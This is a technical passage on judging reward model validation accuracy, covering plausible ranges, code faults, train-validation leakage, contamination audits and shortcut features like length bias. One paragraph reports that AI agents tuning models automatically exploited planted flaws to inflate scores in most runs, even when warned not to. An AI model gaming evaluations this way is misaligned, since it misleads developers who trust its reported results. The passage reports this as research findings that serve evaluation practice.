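Model size and the amount of data also affect accuracy, though less than the choice of pairs does. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 points of validation accuracy and each doubling of model size about 1.8, or roughly 3 and 11 points over the full ranges. Anthropic also found that multiplying the data or parameters by a given factor added a roughly constant number of points, and the accuracy of Meta's models was still rising when they had been trained on all the annotations Meta had. A small model that scores 60% on data where a large one scores 70% may therefore have nothing wrong with it.

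### When 85% or more is plausible

High accuracies are believable on pairs that people would rarely disagree about. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in summaries, so that whoever had done something now had it done to them. Their larger reward model preferred the original summary 97% of the time, although it agreed with labelers on only 62–71% of ordinary pairs. NVIDIA's 98.1% on reasoning and 95.1% on safety also come from easy or checkable pairs, as does the 87.5% that the proprietary model in *DualEval* scored on mathematics prompts. That model scored only 71.5–74.2% in the other three domains, where the labels also came from people. With just 120 mathematics pairs, the interval is about ±6 points, but the gap is larger than that.

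A domain's name is a poor guide to its difficulty. The best model in RMGAP scored 65.9% on reasoning and 73.2% on safety, far below NVIDIA's figures for categories with the same names. Zhou and Li had checked the mathematics and code responses for correctness, so a reward model could not identify the preferred response by spotting an error. Their safety prompts only sound dangerous, and they filtered out the refusals, which leaves style as the difference between responses in both domains.

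RMGAP is also designed so that a reward model can't score well by judging general quality alone. For each task, language models wrote four responses in contrasting styles, varying in features such as formality and conciseness. A language model then wrote four prompts, each making a different response the appropriate choice. Two language models reviewed the material, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random 20% by hand. Any two responses can be compared under both of their prompts, and the correct choice changes with the prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the better-written response would therefore be right exactly 50% of the time. By comparison, 70% is a respectable result. One model trained with direct preference optimisation (a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model) scored 55.4%,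 which indicates almost no sensitivity to the prompt.

Personalized RewardBench comes close to this design. A language model wrote the chosen response to meet a given user's stated criteria and the rejected one to avoid them. In their main test, Ma and colleagues did not show the reward models the user's profile, so accuracy on purely personal differences should have been near chance. Yet the best model reached 72–76%. They attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what people generally like. Their human ratings support this explanation, since annotators scored the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness than the chosen ones on a five-point scale.

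High accuracy can also reflect a real difference in quality when the chosen responses come from a capable model and the rejected ones from a much weaker model. Ma and colleagues note that the original RewardBench drew rejected responses from smaller models. But a reward model can score just as well on such pairs by recognising the weaker model's style, which is a shortcut feature.

Reward models can reach higher accuracy on AI labels than on human ones because AI labels are more consistent. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* used one language model to label responses to legal questions, then rebuilt the preference pairs from the labels of three other models. The other models' labels preserved 91.7% of the original preferences and reversed only 1.2%, with the rest presumably becoming ties. A reward model trained on such labels could legitimately reach 85% or 90%, and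 a figure near 70% would be more disappointing than on human data. A model without that training doesn't get this benefit. The untuned 2-billion-parameter model in the table scored 61.8%, with an interval of about ±8 points on 156 test pairs.

Taken together, the reported figures suggest these ranges:

| Kind of validation data | Plausible accuracy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One human label per pair, open-ended responses of similar quality | 60–75% | Several datasets and companies |
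| Both responses from a policy already trained with RLHF | 57–62% | One dataset, older models |
| Several human judgements combined for each pair | 72–80% | One dataset, generative models |
| Human pairs with a strong stated preference | 80–95% | One company |
| Right against wrong answers, or clear-cut safety pairs | 83–98% | Several benchmarks |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style or personal fit | 60–76% | Two benchmarks, stronger models |
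| AI labels, with a reward model trained on the same judge | 85% or more possible | Inferred from agreement between AI judges |

These ranges are inferences from a modest number of published results and should not serve as a pass mark. Lambert writes that best practices for training reward models "are not strongly established" and depend on the application, so the field is not settled enough to supply one. An accuracy of 88% on single human labels for open-ended chat would still be surprising, because it would imply that annotators agree at least 79% of the time. Developers who saw it should check for leakage or shortcut features before treating it as a good result.

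### Values near 50%

With 1,000 pairs, a model that scores at random will have an accuracy between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. An accuracy in that range has several possible causes, some of them harmless.

Accuracy near 50% may mean that the two responses in each pair are too similar in quality. Meta's models got about 55% on pairs that annotators rated as negligibly different or were unsure about. It may also mean that the test data is very different from the data the reward model trained on. SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model that Meta used for comparison, scored 75.7% on Stanford's SHP preference data and 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness pairs.

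An average near 50% can result from opposite errors in different parts of the data. Researchers sometimes use an ordinary language model as a reward model by adding up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. Every token makes the sum more negative, so the method tends to favour short responses. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, fourteen untuned models that scored responses this way were barely above chance on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of whether answers stick to the documents provided. Most did better on pairs where the concise answer was right than on pairs where the complete answer was right. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens reduces this effect, and the paper does this on its own legal benchmark.

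Other causes are faults in the code. The most common ones leave the reward model intact but feed it the wrong text or read the wrong output:

- Truncation. If the code keeps only the first 2,000 tokens and the conversation before the response is longer than that, the two inputs are identical. They receive the same score, which the strict accuracy formula counts as an error. OpenAI avoided the problem for InstructGPT by removing prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and limiting responses to 1,000, so that both fitted in the model's 2,000-token window. The legal study dropped 27 of the 400 ContextualJudgeBench test pairs because they exceeded its limit.
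- Wrong chat template. Chat models rely on special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A reward model that learned to score responses with one set of markers may give nearly meaningless scores with another.
- Score read at the wrong token. A reward model normally gives its score at the last token of the response. To process responses of different lengths together, the code pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. If it then takes the output at the final position, it reads the score at a filler token, where training never gave the output any meaning.

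A few quick tests separate these faults from hard data. Exact ties between long, different responses suggest truncation. A response should get the same score, up to rounding, whether the model processes it alone or in a padded batch. The model can also be tested on very easy pairs. Both of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models preferred a post's own title to a random title as a summary at least 97% of the time. A model that scores 53% on both such a test and the validation set is probably broken. If it passes the easy test but scores 53% on the validation set, the validation pairs are probably close in quality or unlike the training data.

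If the model has learned nothing even from its training data, developers can train it repeatedly on the same hundred pairs. A working setup should memorise them and reach nearly 100% training accuracy. Failure to do so suggests a fault, such as a learning rate of zero or an output layer that is not being updated. Reaching that accuracy does not show that the labels are correct, because a large model can also memorise random labels.

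### Values well below 50%

A reward model can be reliably wrong only if its scores carry information about the labels. Accuracy of 30% on 1,000 pairs therefore means that the model has learned something, but its scores tend to run opposite to the validation labels.

The simplest explanation for an accuracy well below 50% is that someone has swapped the chosen and rejected responses. If there are no ties, this turns an accuracy of 70% into 30%. It could easily happen with Anthropic's data. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful response in the helpfulness conversations, but they picked the more harmful one in the harmlessness conversations, where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. A developer who treated every pick as the preferred response would reverse the labels for the harmlessness conversations.

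Partial swaps are harder to notice. Reversing 30% of the validation labels lowers a model's measured accuracy from 70% to 58%, which looks like an ordinary weak result. Calculating accuracy separately for each data source would reveal the problem. Accuracy cannot reveal a swap in both the training and the validation data, because the model learns the reversed preference and still scores a healthy 70%. It then trains the policy towards the worse responses. Only reading some high-scoring and low-scoring responses will catch this.

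Accuracy can also fall well below 50% with correct labels if the reward model scores replies by different criteria from the labelers. SteamSHP-XL scored 66.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but 34.2% on its harmlessness pairs. Swapped labels in the test set are an unlikely cause, because another public model scored 68.4% on the harmlessness pairs and Meta's safety model scored 74.7%. More likely, SteamSHP-XL rewards answering the question, while the crowdworkers' labels favour the reply that declines. *Llama 2* describes the same tension between helpfulness and safety, and Meta trained two reward models partly because of it.

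A single misleading feature can have the same effect on a narrow set of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues added the sentence "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, and the larger one 74.5%. Many other Reddit posts ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that such endings are good in general.

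### Training accuracy and validation accuracy

Validation accuracy alone doesn't show whether a disappointing reward model has failed to learn or has learned the wrong things. Training accuracy helps to tell these apart. The following combinations are invented, for a dataset of single human labels where about 70% would be normal:

| Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
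| 50% | 50% | Nothing learned: faulty code or labels without signal |
| 71% | 69% | Ordinary result after one pass |
| 97% | 66% | Memorised training pairs |
| 71% | 50% | Validation text processed differently, or from an unfamiliar source |
| 71% | 30% | Validation labels swapped |
| 71% | 86% | Easier or cleaner validation pairs, or leakage |

Comparing training accuracy with annotator agreement can show memorisation without the need for validation accuracy. At 73% agreement, the accuracy ceiling is at most 84%, so training accuracy clearly above 84% on a large dataset must come from memorising individual labels, including those that most other labelers would have reversed.

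The main reason to train on the data only once is to avoid memorisation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models were quite sensitive to repeated passes, which quickly led to "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Meta settled on one pass after longer training led to overfitting in early experiments, and Anthropic typically used one as well. With a single pass, the accuracy curve also shows how performance grows with the amount of data. If the curve is still rising at the end, more comparisons would probably help.

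A reward model can train on the same response several times in a single pass over the pairs. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, with each response appearing in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass. It had often already trained on both responses in a pair, and sometimes the answer followed from earlier pairs, because if A beat B and B beat C, then A beats C. Training accuracy measured during such a pass is too high, even though no pair is repeated. OpenAI fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that the model processed each response once and updated on all its comparisons together. Validation accuracy and loss both improved considerably.

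Developers often save several versions of a reward model during training and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. That version's reported accuracy is then slightly too high, because the choice favours versions that scored well by chance on those particular pairs. With ten equally good versions and 1,000 validation pairs at about 70% accuracy, the bias is at most about 2 percentage points, and usually less because successive versions make many of the same mistakes. Testing the chosen version once on a separate test set removes this bias.

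## Leakage between training and validation data

A separate validation set is only useful if its pairs are independent of the training pairs. Leakage occurs when information about the validation labels reaches the reward model through its training data or through artefacts of how developers built the data. The model may then judge a leaked pair correctly from memory or by relying on an artefact, so its correct answer is weak evidence of how it will judge new responses.

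### Duplicate pairs

The simplest leak is a pair that appears in both the training and validation sets. Many preference collections merge older ones, so copies are easy to miss. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF among the sources of the popular training collection Preference 700K. The reward model benchmark in *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was built from the same two datasets. A model trained on Preference 700K may therefore have trained on some of the benchmark's material.

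Near-duplicates, such as the same pair with a reworded prompt, have the same effect and are harder to find. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) built an artificial prediction task in which test rows had near-copies in the training data. Part of each target value was random, so a method could recover the exact value only by copying it from the near-copy. The equivalent in preference data is a labeler's arbitrary choice between two equally good responses. A reward model that has memorised that choice can reproduce it on a near-duplicate validation pair and so exceed the accuracy ceiling.

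Code can also create duplicates. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint, corrects its earlier results on Anthropic's preference data. A small classifier had picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, but its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. With whole pairs held out, accuracy was about 61%. Such overlap can occur when code stores each pair in both orders and then splits the rows at random, because a training row can then reveal the answer to a test row that contains the same pair in reverse order.

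The same fault lowered another of Kirin's results to 21.75%. That classifier labelled single replies as chosen or rejected. The two replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so the classifier receives similar inputs for both, but their labels are opposite. A classifier that memorised one reply would probably give the other the same label, which is always wrong.

### Pairs from one prompt

Different pairs can leak too if they share responses. Suppose a labeler ranks four responses to a prompt from A (best) to D (worst). The ranking gives six pairs, and some of them imply the answers to others:

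| Held-out pair | Training pairs that imply the answer |
|---|---|
| A over B | None |
| B over C | None |
| C over D | None |
| A over C | A over B and B over C |
| B over D | B over C and C over D |
| A over D | A over B and B over D, or A over C and C over D, or all three neighbouring pairs |

If training on A over B and B over C leads a reward model to score A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C without any explicit reasoning.

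If developers hold out a random 10% of the pairs, the training pairs imply the answers to about 43% of the held-out ones. A model that memorised every training comparison and guessed wherever they implied no answer would have an accuracy of about 72%, a normal value for human comparisons, even though it couldn't judge new responses. Longer rankings leak more, and with K responses per prompt, memorisation alone can reach an accuracy of almost 1 − 1/K, which is 75% for four responses and 89% for nine.

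For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of up to nine responses per prompt and put all of each prompt's comparisons in the same batch to prevent overfitting. Lambert adds that averaging the loss over each prompt's comparisons keeps prompts with many responses from dominating training.

This grouping affects training but does not by itself keep a prompt's pairs out of the validation set. OpenAI did that by splitting the data by user ID, so no user with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also describes removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and limiting each user to 200 prompts. Because the validation prompts came from other users, overfitting lowered validation accuracy and OpenAI noticed it. With a random split of pairs, memorisation could have raised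 validation accuracy instead.

### Shared conversations and labelers

Each turn of a conversation can supply a preference pair. If the conversation continues from the chosen reply, the prompt of a later pair contains the chosen reply from the earlier one. Splitting by prompt does not prevent this leak, because the prompt text differs at every turn. Developers have to put all pairs from a conversation in the same set.

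A labeler's personal taste can leak between the sets if the labeler contributes to both. Another task by Prasad and colleagues shows the mechanism with artificial data. Each outcome includes a fixed amount specific to its source, such as a user or device, which a model can look up if the source also appears in the training data but cannot predict for a new source. A labeler who always prefers bullet points has a similar effect. The reward model's input doesn't identify the labeler, but the prompt may indicate who it was if labelers write their own prompts or specialise in certain topics. In OpenAI's test with unfamiliar labelers, accuracy was about 3 points lower, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect in one dataset.

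### Artefacts of data processing

Chosen and rejected responses sometimes pass through different code before training. For example, a developer might take the chosen responses from a hand-edited file and the rejected ones directly from a language model whose outputs all end with an end-of-text mark. A reward model usually produces its score at the last token, so it can easily learn that responses with the mark are worse. Stray spaces, missing line breaks or a length limit applied to only one side can also reveal the label. Validation pairs that went through the same code contain the same cues, so accuracy on them could approach 100% even if they share no text with the training pairs. The writing style of the language model that produced each response can be a similar cue, but style is part of the response itself.

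A cut-off response is a legitimate signal if the labeler also saw it cut off, since an unfinished answer is worse. If the code shortened the response after the labeler judged it, the signal is an artefact. Truncation can also lower accuracy, as it did in an earlier version of the study, where Kirin cut the ends off long conversations. This made the two texts identical in 7.7% of held-out pairs and lowered accuracy by four to five points.

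Models that read both responses together can also be influenced by their order. Kirin trained such a model with the responses in random order but always put the preferred response first when testing it. In a rerun of that test, the model scored 94.9%, but only 19.2% with the order reversed. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%. Choosing the best version by validation accuracy made the problem worse, because accuracy with the preferred response first peaked at the version most biased towards the first position. A standard reward model can't have this fault, since it scores each response separately.

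### Repeated tuning on one validation set

Keeping the version with the best validation accuracy biases that accuracy upward, and the bias grows as developers try more settings on the same pairs. If 100 variants all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best measured accuracy can be about 3.6 points too high on 1,000 pairs and about 8 points too high on 200.

This bias builds up on a public benchmark as more people tune on it. Liu and colleagues raised their two models' RewardBench scores to 96.8% and 95.5% by further filtering the training data. They did not release these versions, partly because they could not tell whether the scores reflected better rewards or overfitting.

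AI agents that tune models automatically can make the problem worse. Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents on tasks with planted flaws, and language model judges classed 57.1% of runs as exploiting a flaw to inflate the score. An explicit warning against this reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

### Why leakage can look normal

Let A be the accuracy on clean pairs, M the accuracy on leaked pairs and l the share of pairs that leaked. Then

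measured accuracy = (1 − l)A + lM.

With A = 70% and M = 98%:

| Share of validation pairs leaked | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 72.8% |
| 20% | 75.6% |
| 50% | 84.0% |
| 80% | 92.4% |

If 80% of the validation pairs leak, the accuracy figure looks suspicious, but a 20% leak gives 75.6%, which most readers would accept as a good result on human comparisons. Comparing measured accuracy with its ceiling can also miss a large leak. At 73% annotator agreement the ceiling can be as high as 84%, and half the pairs would have to leak before measured accuracy reached it. A small leak can still change which model a developer picks. With a 20% leak, a reward model with a true accuracy of 64% scores 70.8%, which puts it ahead of a model with no leak that scores 70%.

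The assumed 98% accuracy on leaked pairs may be too high for a model that trains on each pair only once. If it were 85%, a 20% leak would raise the measured accuracy to 73%. Even repeated exposure doesn't guarantee near-perfect scores, at least when language models have to write answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. Its score on one benchmark rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while its score on another stayed at 77.5%.

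### The Skywork-Reward audit

In the best-documented case of overlap in reward model training data, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI trained two reward models on about 80,000 pairs, and the larger one topped the RewardBench leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 prompts in one part of the data, Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B had generated this part, and the maintainers suspected that its training data included the benchmark's prompts.

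Liu and colleagues searched for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) shared by the training and benchmark prompts, with n from 7 to 13. They then removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra, which turned version 0.1 of the dataset into version 0.2. They searched two other widely used collections as well:

| Training data | Matching training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
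| Skywork version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% after retraining on version 0.2, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. If the models had benefited from memorised answers, the scores should have fallen. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, but they did not examine the pairs closely enough to confirm this.

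The most likely reason there was no drop is that the removed pairs shared only their prompts with RewardBench. Llama wrote the responses in those pairs, and another reward model chose between them. Training on such a pair does not reveal which of RewardBench's two responses to that prompt is correct, so finding a shared prompt is weaker evidence of leakage than finding a shared pair with its label.

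The result does not show that contamination is harmless in general, or that removing it improves reward models. The gains were about half a point, which could be chance variation between training runs, and each model's score fell in one of the four categories. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, and the description of the original training doesn't mention doing this. A better comparison would have removed the same number of unmatched pairs from Magpie Ultra.

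Version 0.2 still overlapped with RewardBench. The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Liu and colleagues also trained on a version with all detected matches removed and got nearly identical scores. This is better evidence that the overlap had not inflated the original results, although that version could still contain matches that the search missed.

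### Unseen prompts in RewardBench 2

Another approach is to build a benchmark from unpublished prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues selected them from a larger pool and checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. They mainly wanted to keep the prompts for testing reward models separate from those for testing the resulting policies, because overlap could make a benchmark appear to predict policy quality better than it does.

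The drop of about 20 points from the original RewardBench comes partly from the harder tasks and the best-of-four format, so it doesn't measure how much leakage had inflated the older scores.

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions correlated more weakly for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the first version. A benchmark of unseen prompts avoids this only at first, because its prompts can enter training data once they are public.

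### Preference leakage between related models

Leakage can occur without shared text if the language model that generates the responses is related to the one that judges them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if they belong to the same family.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate student models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other. For each student in a pair, the researchers calculated how far its win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. The leakage score is the average of the two students' results. If each student won 60% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher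 and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, the score would be 20%.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in the two comparisons involving Gemini and nearly absent in the third. It grew as the teacher's answers made up more of the training data. Li and colleagues attribute it to features such as style and wording that students learn from their teachers. Teachers may also differ in the qualities they prefer, and the score does not separate these differences from a preference for familiar wording.

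Li and colleagues did not measure reward model accuracy, but the same bias could easily affect it. If one AI judge labels both the training and the validation pairs, and favours responses from a related model, the reward model can learn that favouritism, which then counts as correct in validation. Validating against labels from people or an unrelated judge would expose the problem.

### Choosing the split

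Developers can prevent many leaks by assigning whole groups of pairs to either the training set or the validation set. Splitting by prompt keeps pairs from the same ranking together, and some datasets are already split this way. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits preference data from creative fields by context, such as the prompt or question. Comparing validation accuracy under a split by prompt with accuracy under a random split gives a rough estimate of the leakage, provided the model is retrained for each split. Prompts that differ by a few words still count as separate, so developers need to group near-duplicates first.

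Splitting by labeler shows how well the model predicts the preferences of new labelers, but a drop in accuracy may reflect real differences in taste. Splitting by source, such as by holding out a whole dataset, removes the benefit of learning artefacts specific to one source, but it also changes the kind of pairs in the test. Combining splits leaves a small validation set and many unused pairs. If a developer holds out 20% of prompts and 20% of labelers, and labelers are spread evenly over prompts, only 4% of pairs are new in both respects. 64% are available for training, and the remaining 32% fit neither set because they are new in only one respect.

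### Searching for overlap

Exact matching misses duplicates with small edits, while looser matching flags unrelated texts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a training prompt if it matches a test prompt exactly after normalisation, or if the two share enough n-grams and something specific, such as a quoted title or named entity. Matching single words would have flagged long writing prompts just for containing common academic phrases. The procedure removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

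N-gram searches can miss short prompts and paraphrases. A search for seven or more consecutive shared words cannot match "What is the capital of France?", which has six. An embedding search turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for texts with similar numbers. It can find some paraphrases, but it also returns prompts that only share a topic, so someone has to read the matches and choose a similarity cut-off.

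Leakage can enter through the language model on which a reward model is built, and searching the preference data cannot find it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public models a few test questions from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval with their reference solutions, none of which were in its input, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. A reward model built on the ERNIE model could recognise a correct HumanEval solution from memory. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits this risk by choosing benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model. This helps less if a benchmark reuses older prompts.

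### Re-scoring and fresh labels

Once developers have found matches, they can compare accuracy on the matched and unmatched validation pairs. Higher accuracy on the matched pairs may come from leakage or from popular prompts being easier. To separate the two, developers can train a second reward model as a control, with the matches removed from its training data. Suppose the original model scores 90% on matched pairs and 70% on the others, while the control scores 80% and 70%. Leakage would then account for about 10 points of the original model's 20-point gap, and easier pairs for the other 10.

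*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts all leaked items as wrong instead of removing them. This lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first to last among the four models. The rule is very harsh for pairwise accuracy. If a reward model's true accuracy is 70% and 20% of the pairs leaked, the rule gives 56%, while removing the leaked pairs gives the correct 70% if they were no easier than the rest.

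Benchmark builders can also keep half of the test secret and compare model scores on the two halves. *MMLU-CF* (2024), a knowledge test, does this with a public validation set and a hidden test set. Before the public half came out, 96% of the score differences between the halves were below one point, so a larger gap later would suggest leakage. The method cannot detect a leak that affects both halves equally, such as a formatting artefact.

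The strongest check is a fresh set of pairs labelled after training has finished, because none of its labels can have entered the training data and nobody has tuned on it. The set should use new prompts, since old ones could still leak through rankings, and format chosen and rejected responses the same way. The labelers, the instructions and the models that write the responses should stay the same, or accuracy may fall just because the new pairs are harder. Small leaks take many labels to detect. With 1,000 old and 1,000 fresh pairs, the difference in accuracy has an interval of about ±4 points, enough to detect the 5.6-point inflation from a 20% leak but not the 2.8 points from a 10% leak. Detecting the 10% leak takes about 2,000 pairs in each set, and even then the result is borderline.

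## Shortcut features that raise accuracy without tracking quality

Fresh validation pairs remove leakage, but a reward model can still score well on them by relying on a shortcut feature. This is a property, such as length or source model, that predicts the label in a dataset without being the reason a response is better. If labelers chose the longer response in most training pairs, they probably did so in most validation pairs too, because the same people judged responses from the same language models. A reward model that has learned to favour length then does well on both sets, however carefully developers split the data.

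Suppose labelers chose the longer response in 80% of pairs. In this invented example, model A relies heavily on length, while model B does equally well whichever response is longer:

| Pairs | Always choose the longer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen (80% of pairs) | 100% | 95% | 78% |
| Shorter response chosen (20% of pairs) | 0% | 30% | 78% |
| All pairs | 80% | 82% | 78% |
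| Equal mix of both kinds | 50% | 62.5% | 78% |

Developers who compare only overall accuracy would pick model A, although it is just 2 points more accurate than a rule that ignores the text. The choice would hurt them in RLHF, because a policy can always write longer responses. Best-of-n sampling with model A would tend to return the longest candidate, and policy gradient training would lengthen responses even where the extra text adds nothing.

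### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested which features a reward model picks up from its training data. They used two datasets of conversations in which users judged the responses to their own prompts. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,396 users, who rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They took 137,000 English pairs from COMMUNITY, in which about 770 users in India and the United States each time picked the best of four responses from a single model.

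For each dataset, the researchers trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from five. They kept all of a user's pairs together to prevent leakage. They then calculated, for each pair,

memorisation = (average probability given to the correct choice after training on the pair) − (average probability given to it without training on the pair).

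If these averages are 90% and 40%, the difference of 50 points is memorisation, and the model could not have worked out the answer from other users' data. Such pairs were rare, and the model usually favoured the chosen response either way.

The reward model had 1 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it for three epochs instead of one to make memorisation easier to study. Its held-out accuracy was best after one epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. All four values are ordinary for single human labels.

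To find out what memorisation depends on, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness and whether it complied with the request. They added what the datasets record about users and source models, then trained a small neural network to predict the reward model's results from the differences between the two responses. The features explained this much of the variation between pairs:

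| Quantity predicted | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Result after training on the pair | 56% | 63% |
| Result without training on the pair | 52% | 38% |
| Memorisation (the difference) | 39% | 33% |

Not all of this is due to shortcuts, because one of the strongest features was how much better users considered the chosen response.

That feature led to the first finding, that much of what the reward model memorised was easy pairs. The more clearly users preferred a response, the better the model did on the pair after training on it. Without that training, the strength of the preference made much less difference. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal model would learn general rules for obvious pairs and memorise only the difficult ones. They suspect the cause is the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the margin grows on pairs the model already orders correctly. On PRISM,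 the training loss also took the users' ratings into account, which may explain part of the pattern, but the pattern also appeared on COMMUNITY, where the loss did not use ratings.

The model also memorised how the datasets had been put together. On PRISM, the source model was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward model had learned which language models users generally liked, and its ranking of the 21 models was close to theirs. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward model was somewhat less accurate on pairs it had trained on and much less accurate on pairs it had not. Splitting the data by user could not reveal this, because the same 21 models wrote the responses on both sides of the split.

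On COMMUNITY, where all responses came from one model, the equivalent was a group of users with at most a secondary education. The reward model did much worse on this group's pairs when they were left out of its training data. It was never given users' education level, so it must have picked up the difference from their prompts and choices. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics, but nearly everyone in the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had added to include more people with less education. They conclude that the model had memorised a trace of the recruitment process. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so these users may instead have had different preferences.

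The reward model relied too heavily on length and compliance when judging unfamiliar pairs. It did well on pairs it hadn't trained on when the chosen response was longer and more complex, or did what the user asked. When users had preferred a short answer or a refusal, it usually had to memorise the pair to get it right. The most memorised pairs in PRISM included some with a one-word chosen response. These effects were weaker on COMMUNITY, where the responses were more alike and refusals were rare.

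The study shows only associations, because the researchers did not alter any feature to measure its effect. They held out each pair only five times, which makes its memorisation score noisy. A smaller rerun on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but much larger models may differ. Training for three epochs probably produced more memorisation than the usual single pass would.

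### Length

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets and used them to train policies. They then trained other policies with a reward that depended only on length. It was highest for responses of a set target length and ignored their content. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, compared each policy with the model it had started from:

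| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | People | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
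| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. On WebGPT, policy training with the reward model lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the increase in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the maximum length.

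Simulated judges may favour long responses, but this could explain only part of the result, because picking the longest of eight responses helped on only one dataset. Both kinds of training penalised moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the win rate of the length-only policy fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its responses by making them more descriptive.

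The WebGPT column also shows that a reward model can give too much weight to a weak cue. Labelers preferred the longer response only 55.7% of the time, yet the model's scores rose strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the training process. The models had low confidence on most pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. Verhoeven and colleagues' finding about easy pairs may reflect the same process.

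Many corrections for length bias assume that each extra word adds the same amount to the score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from response length alone. On Anthropic's preference data, the predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word would therefore be too weak for short responses or too strong for long ones.

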